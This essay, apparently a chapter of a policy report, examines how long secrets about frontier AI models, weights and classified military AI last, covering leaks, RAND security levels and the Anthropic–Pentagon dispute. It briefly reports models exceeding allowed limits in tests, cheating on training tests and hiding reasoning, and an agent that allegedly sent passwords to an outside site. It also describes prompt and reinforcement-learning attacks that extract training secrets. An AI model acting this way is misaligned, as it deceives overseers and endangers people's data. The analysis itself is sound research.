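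Employees revealed OpenAI's plans for two models. Shortly after the June dispute over Fable, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, and two people familiar with the matter told The Information. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. OpenAI published its own account of the decision more than seven weeks later, on November 18, according to Infobae. It has not released the model, so outsiders cannot measure how much better it is than GPT-6 Astra.

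The largest leak came on November 24, when Axios published an article based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarizes it. Many employees thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were too dangerous for the public, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The article described models that cheat on their training tests and hide their reasoning, but it did not give outsiders a way to check how capable those models are.

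Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed part of the reporting in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training for its next model, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The essay argues that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Danger has therefore joined cost and secrecy as a reason to keep models internal, and a company that holds a model back for safety usually wants people to know.

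### How long the secrecy lasted

Outsiders have rough dates for both the completion and the exposure of only one of these models, Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Its existence stayed secret for one or two months, and customers waited about four months for access. Kokotajlo's three to nine months fits the customers' wait better than the period of secrecy. For the other models, outsiders know when the news came out but not how long the company had kept the model secret. A model that stayed completely hidden would not appear in the record at all, so the record probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

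The Axios article allows a rough check on the leak rates in Grimes's paper. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ perhaps 13,300 people, if OpenAI has reached its hiring target. If 24 of the article's sources worked at these companies, at least 0.18 percent of the staff talked to one news outlet within a year, over seven times Grimes's highest leak rate. If each person has a 0.18 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.9 percent for a company of 5,000 and about 9 percent for a team of 50. So Kokotajlo's point about automation matters a great deal. But the sources talked because the models frightened them, and some may not have been employees. A team of 50 picked for loyalty would probably leak less, unless the models frightened its members too.

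Hiding a model's existence gives a developer less advantage every month, because rivals can now assume that OpenAI and Anthropic have better models than the ones they sell. Soviet analysts could similarly assume after 1975 that the Pentagon was working on stealth. But rivals lack a reliable figure for how good the hidden model is, the equivalent of a stealth aircraft's radar cross-section.

Even a model's owner may not have a precise measure of its capability. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident in its judgment of Model 2 than of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The outside evaluators the companies agreed to admit are supposed to have the same access as employees, but the commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they aren't getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect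 their intellectual property.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell when a company is training a model. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run start in January. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. Without that disclosure, the delay would probably have gone unnoticed.

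Keeping a model internal can lengthen the owner's head start even after the model becomes known. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow.

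The estimate covers more than distillation, and some of the other routes stay open even if a model is unreleased. It also does not cover American competitors. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei describing leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". Between two companies that close, *r* is small, and even a perfectly hidden model would give its owner a lead of only a few months.

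A single discovery may lose its value even faster. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped find a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major new encryption standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. People had speculated about such a result for days beforehand, according to The Business Times, and Reuters learned of the planned announcement from three sources.

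### Guarding the weights

None of these disclosures gave anyone the weights. In its 2024 study of how to protect them, RAND described the attackers at each of its five security levels partly by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
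| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same services on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

For a government that is short of advanced chips, spending a billion dollars to steal a model, the top of RAND's scale, could be a reasonable alternative to training one. Renting the chips for the example training run in the data center section would cost about $700 million, and an actual developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments.

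To reach SL5, a company would have to keep the weights on a network almost completely cut off from the outside, and let staff use them only through a few narrow, closely watched interfaces. Guards would inspect devices going in and out. Engineers would have to make sure that the chips and other hardware had no hidden flaws and that an attacker could not learn anything from their power use or radio signals. RAND's researchers doubted that anyone could do all this yet, and expected it to take years and require help from national security agencies.

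The companies are well below that. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it reported more than 100 measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Its policy at the time was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable state programs or sophisticated insiders. That is close to SL3 but falls short on insider threats like the one Linwei Ding posed at Google. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, put a typical leading American laboratory at SL2 in early 2026, working toward SL3.

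Anthropic has since set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security problems and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Well over 100 people are moving from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring. These are the company's own figures, and they cannot be converted into a RAND security level. The delay is more informative, since Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a close race partly because it was not satisfied with the protection of weights that did not exist yet.

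### Why customers make it harder

A company that sells access to a model has to put copies of the weights on many machines in many data centers, often ones owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Each copy has to be in usable form while the model answers questions, so the company cannot simply lock it away. The machines have to accept text from strangers, some of whom will be looking for flaws in the software. Engineers need access at all hours to keep the service running. Users can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

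A model that only employees use can run on fewer machines, all in one place, and the company can shut it down for a day without losing customers. The company can also set a much lower limit on how much data may leave the machines.

A company can limit outgoing data much more tightly if only its employees use a model, which gives it far more time to notice someone stealing the weights. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Moonshot's Kimi K3, stored at one byte each, so the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. A popular service might write a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The limit on outgoing data has to be at least that high, and a thief inside the system who could use all of it would copy out the weights in 17 hours. If 5,000 employees each get a million tokens a day from an internal model, the total is 20 gigabytes, and the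 same theft at that limit would take 140 days.

The limit works only if it covers everything that leaves. A company that uses its internal model for research gives it tools, code and sometimes internet access, each of which is another way out. Employees who work with the model every day can also copy things, as Ding did for almost a year. An internal model is easier to guard than a public one, but a company cannot isolate its best model completely while using it to speed up research.

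The weights only need to stay secret until rivals have a model as good, because they then lose most of their value. Rivals have recently caught up four to eight months after a release, but might take more than a year if the company never released the model. SL3 is probably enough to protect the weights from criminals and ordinary competitors for that long, but the companies do not promise in their own policies to protect them from an intelligence service that makes the theft a priority.

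Outsiders can't tell whether such a theft has already happened, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. Britain did not arrest Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, until February 1950, five months after the first Soviet test.

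## What a classified military AI effort could protect

A military that runs its own AI has some of the stealth program's advantages. It does not need to sell anything, and the law lets it decide who may know about it. But the models that the US military is known to use on classified networks come from companies that sell closely related models to the public, so a rival can learn a good deal about the military's models by using the public ones.

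### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a GPT-4-based model on a cloud isolated from the internet, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had released GPT-4 14 months earlier. Until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*.

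On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection to put their AI on its classified networks. The morning's press release listed only seven companies, and Oracle joined later that day, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The final text, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names no models, prices or start dates. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department.)

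The Pentagon therefore protected some details of the effort but did not try to hide its existence. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, working partly from Pentagon press releases, concluded that the United States has begun to build a lasting, upgradable system that connects frontier models, cloud computing and operational data inside classified networks.

The military also has GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, even though the Pentagon approved it only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT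 today*).

Smaller firms do much of the work of making commercial AI usable on secret data. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market for this work was probably worth $2 billion. Each such firm increases the number of people who know which AI systems the military uses.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Talks collapsed in February 2026, and in March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave itself six months to switch suppliers, and American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

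Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

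The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov, its version for government users, after delivery. The judges still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The same is true of any company that trains and updates a model for the military. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

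The military had mostly moved off Anthropic's AI by the time of the appeals ruling. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

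Rivals could learn a lot from this dispute without spying. During the fighting in Iran, people familiar with the operations told Bloomberg that Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's widely used military data platform, and had become central to the campaign. Michael later said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. By contrast, Lockheed never argued publicly with the Air Force about how pilots might use the F-117.

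*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained through a public records lawsuit. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the records also showed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a request.

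### Why a home computer was faster

In September 2026 an unnamed US official told DefenseScoop that a paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions around the government's models more than the models themselves. On GenAI.mil, the official could not connect a model to other software, build agents or give the model access to an inbox.

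This is one official's impression of an unclassified platform. It also fits poorly with the Pentagon's claim that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there by May, although the official and the Pentagon may define "agent" differently. But if the official is roughly right, a government can have a frontier model and still get little out of it, and a rival that knows only which model the military uses would overestimate what the military can do with it.

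Engineers seem to get better results when they build tools alongside the people who will use them. A Pentagon team worked from a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team, described the work in November, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

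### Three designs for a more secret program

The first design is to fine-tune a commercial model on classified data. Until recently, the military used models to process secret documents but did not train them on those documents. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to start doing so. A company would supply a copy of its model, and the training would take place in a data center accredited for classified work. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

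A model trained on classified data could answer more accurately when a situation resembles past ones the public never heard about, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Since then, there seems to have been no public confirmation that any company has begun training on classified data.

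A second design would copy Lockheed's Skunk Works. A company would give perhaps 50 to 200 people with security clearances their own offices, a share of its chips and its newest unreleased model. They could change the model much more deeply than fine-tuning does, for instance by training it on radar or sonar recordings from the beginning. The company's ordinary work would hide their chip use. Nobody has publicly identified such a team, but outsiders would not expect to know about one if it existed.

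The comparison with Lockheed is imperfect because a stealth engineer who quit had few places to use what they knew, while an AI researcher could take a secret team's training ideas to a competitor.

The third design is a full national project, and Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how large one could get. Their first method starts from money. The Apollo program took 0.8 percent of US national output at its peak, which is about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent of this buys chips for three years, that a dollar at first buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and that it buys 30 percent more each year. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, and a less precise number format doubles the speed. The result is

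0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × 244 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Their second method extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumes the government pools most of the chips. It gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two results and is about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4.

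The date now looks out of reach, since the government had started no such effort by December 2026. The government could still take over chips that companies already have. Berg and Ho thought that pooling these chips would by itself multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five.

Their 7.4 GW power estimate also looks low. They assumed that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year and counted only the power the chips would use at 40 percent utilization. At Colossus 2's power per H100-equivalent, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 GW, more than all the sites in Epoch AI's database combined.

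### What securing a national project would take

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying how to secure such a project and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence officials and laboratory staff. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They add that US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies as China does, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does.

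Many of the weak points identified are in the data center buildings. One of the former special forces operators who toured a data center that cost about $2 billion judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a critical component. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months.

Harris and Harris also worry about foreign-made parts. Most American substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server, keep working when it is switched off, and give whoever controls them privileged access to it. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so Harris and Harris want the government to start before it decides on a project. They also want it to build a new data center with security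 designed in.

Much of this rests on anonymous interviews, and the authors blacked out many details, so outsiders cannot check the most alarming claims. The argument about supply chains is easier to verify and probably stronger. The findings also suggest a risk in pooling the laboratories. A spy at one company today can steal that company's methods, but if the government merged the staffs, one spy might reach every company's. The project could prevent this by limiting what each staff member knows, but it would then lose some of the benefit of putting them together.

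The next table compares the three designs by what a rival could learn about each of the five secrets, by what route, and roughly how long protection would last. The times are guesses based on the cases and estimates in earlier sections. The two years for a national project come from Berg and Ho, who estimate that such a project would be about two years ahead of the trend, and assume that rivals stay on the trend. A well-placed spy could end the protection on the first day in any of these cases.

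| Secret | Commercial model fine-tuned on classified data | Closed team inside a company | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Already public through press releases and news reports: no protection | That a team exists, through reporters or colleagues who notice missing people and chips: a few months to two years | That a project exists, through budgets, construction and company mergers: none once it starts |
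| Scale | Contract values, through lawsuits and budget documents: months. Chips used, through spies: years | Chips used, through the landlord's records: a year or more | Chips and power, through satellite photographs and sales records: months |
| Methods | Commercial training ideas, through papers and job moves: 4 to 8 months. Classified training data, through spies: years | New training ideas, through rediscovery or job moves: 6 to 12 months | New training ideas, through rediscovery or spies: 1 to 2 years |
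| Product | Similar general ability, through rivals' own research: 4 to 8 months. The tuned weights, through theft: until a newer version replaces them | The weights, through theft. Without it, rivals match them in 6 to 14 months | The weights, through theft. Without it, rivals match them in about 2 years |
| Performance and use | General ability, through tests of the public version: none. Military results, through leaks or combat: months to years | Military results, through leaks or combat: until the first large use | Rough ability, through officials' statements and spies: months. Details: until the first large use |

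The closed team is best able to hide its existence and scale, because a national project is too large to hide and the Pentagon has already announced its commercial suppliers. The national project could have the longest lead, but only if it protects its model weights at RAND's highest security level.

### Whether a specialized model keeps its value

Defenders of a separate military model could argue that specialized training gives it a lasting advantage over anything a rival can buy. The commercial frontier makes this doubtful. Suppose specialized training is worth *b* points on some scale of ability, the best commercial models gain *g* points a year, and security testing delays the military version by *s* years. The military model then stays ahead of the newest commercial model for

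T = b / g − s

On Epoch AI's index, where *g* is about 14 points a year, specialized training worth 7 points would give a six-month advantage if the model could be used immediately. Three months of security testing would halve that advantage before anyone could use the model.

For example, in March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model whose training text was about half financial documents. Later that year researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the public tests used to evaluate both. But public tests show little about how useful Bloomberg's private data was for the company's own work.

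A military can also repeat the fine-tuning each time a better commercial model appears. It would then throw away the old weights but keep the data, the tests and the connections to other systems, so it most needs to protect those. Michael, who also had a dispute with Anthropic to justify, made a similar argument for having several suppliers, since the leading company can change from month to month.

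### Which military secrets would last

Military data would probably keep its value longest. A rival can rediscover a training method, but it would have to steal American intelligence reports and sensor recordings. Some of this data goes out of date when the enemy changes its equipment or habits, but a recording of a submarine may be useful for as long as that submarine is in service.

General techniques for specialized training, such as a better way to reward correct answers, will spread through the industry. Outsiders will have a much harder time recreating the examples that experienced analysts have written and the programs that check answers against classified facts.

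An enemy could use test results to judge how much to fear the system. Average scores lose their value when a new model replaces the old one. A list of the model's mistakes may stay useful longer, since the next version may share some of them and an enemy could set traps that exploit them. A rival can find some of these mistakes by testing the public version.

Software flaws are the most perishable of the valuable secrets, because the software's maker can fix them and anyone else can find them. In 2017, RAND researchers studied about 200 secret flaws and the code that exploited them. The flaws lasted almost seven years on average, and the researchers estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 percent within a year. At that rate, 89 percent would remain unknown to outsiders after two years (0.943^2).

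Those figures date from when people did the searching. If two governments point similar models at the same code and the yearly chance of rediscovery rises to 50 percent, only a quarter of the flaws would remain unknown after two years. Based on the lag AISI measured in hacking skills, a government with the better model might have only four to seven months before its rival could search equally well. Using a flaw can also reveal it to the victim. Michael said in May that Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws and patch them, but a careful reader can learn from a published patch where the flaw was.

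The advantage a military gains from connecting models to its weapons and sensors should last for years, because it depends on equipment, communication links and trained people, as stealth depended on Lockheed's and Northrop's workshops. A rival who stole the code of Hetrick's agent would still need officers who knew the task it was built for. In combat, an enemy could notice that American forces find targets faster but might not learn how.

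Operating plans need to stay secret only until the operation, and the usual methods for guarding them do not depend on AI. Reporters learned that Claude was helping American forces in Iran, which is different from learning where those forces would strike next. But a model that reads the plans creates a new way for them to leak.

The tuned weights combine several of these secrets. They may be out of date as a general model within months, but a thief might still want them for the data they have memorized. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Pentagon must also protect the models it trains on its data, because someone could reverse-engineer them to extract the data.

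### How a model reveals what it learned

A security clearance does not give an employee access to everything. Someone with access to top secret documents about satellites may not be allowed to read about agents in Moscow. A model fine-tuned on both sets of documents has no built-in barrier between them, because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights for every document. A user without access to a report may get part of it by typing its beginning or asking a question that only the report answers.

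Training a model to refuse such questions helps but does not remove the information. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that chat-trained versions of Meta's older LLaMA-2 models revealed much less of their training data than the base versions. Longer prompts drew more data out of the base versions but made little difference to the chat versions. Fine-tuning on new tasks had no consistent effect and sometimes increased the leakage.

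Secrets can also leak from a model that has only read them. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models that refused to state a secret still leaked information about it through harmless answers, because the secret slightly changed their word choice.

Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 52 percent of its answers if an attack is planned and in 48 percent if it is not. An observer would learn almost nothing from one answer, but after about 1,700 answers could guess correctly whether an attack was planned about 95 percent of the time. In the study, an attacking program trained by reinforcement learning extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

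A model can also produce a secret that nobody gave it. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical system that reads properly protected maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment reports and deployment plans. If someone asked which units would be least ready in 60 days, the model could combine these sources into a list of the army's weak spots that none of them contained, MeriTalk reported. The government made a similar argument about a man in the *Progressive* case.

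*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a company fine-tune a model only on documents that every intended user may read. This prevents the model from revealing training documents to the wrong user, but it limits what the model can learn, because fewer documents qualify as more people get access. The alternative is a separate model for each group. Ten compartments of secret information can form 1,023 combinations (2^10 − 1). A military would use far fewer, but each one it used would need its own training, tests and updates.

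It is simpler to keep secrets out of the weights and have the model look up documents when a user asks, after the system checks that the user may see them. This is close to how the military already uses commercial models. The approach gives up some of the benefit of training on classified data, and the answers still need protection when passed to someone else. It is probably the better choice for very sensitive material, while fine-tuning makes more sense for sensor data that all of a model's users may see.

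### What the secrecy would cost

Security testing delays updates. GPT-4 took 14 months to reach the intelligence agencies, longer than open-weight developers now take to match a leading model. At that pace, a rival using a free open-weight model could have better AI than an American analyst on a classified network. More recent deployments may be faster, but the Pentagon does not say which versions it runs on classified networks. In October 2026, Pentagon officials acknowledged a wider problem with secrecy, blaming outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and announcing a pilot program to manage them with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

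Slow official tools may also tempt people to use unofficial ones. WIRED reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon system, where it ran for about two months and apparently sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture said independent investigators had found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Even if the allegations are true, they do not explain why the contractor did it.

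Classified work excludes staff who cannot get a clearance, and it can also drive others away. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that several scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind resigned in protest after Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings.

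Researchers, customers and hobbyists look for flaws in public models and often publish them, but only people with clearances could test a classified one. The NSA already runs voluntary tests of commercial models under the June 2026 order, and its staff could examine a military model too. But they would work for the government that wanted to use the model, and their tests would cover fewer unusual situations than millions of customers create.

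Oversight has the same weakness. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public cannot check whether classified users obey those limits, and it learned of the request for a model that rarely refuses only through a lawsuit. Harris and Harris, who favor a secure national project, want controls like those on nuclear weapons so that no single person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked.

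A rival who knows that a project exists but cannot judge its progress may assume the worst. Even if hidden weapons fail to deter other governments, as Keyworth argued in objecting to stealth programs, they can still frighten them. A government that believes its enemy is months from a decisive advantage has reason to speed up its own work, accept more risk or attack a data center. Harris and Harris expect this kind of sabotage.

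The United States once made such a mistake. In the late 1950s Soviet secrecy and boasting persuaded many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded, largely from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programs.
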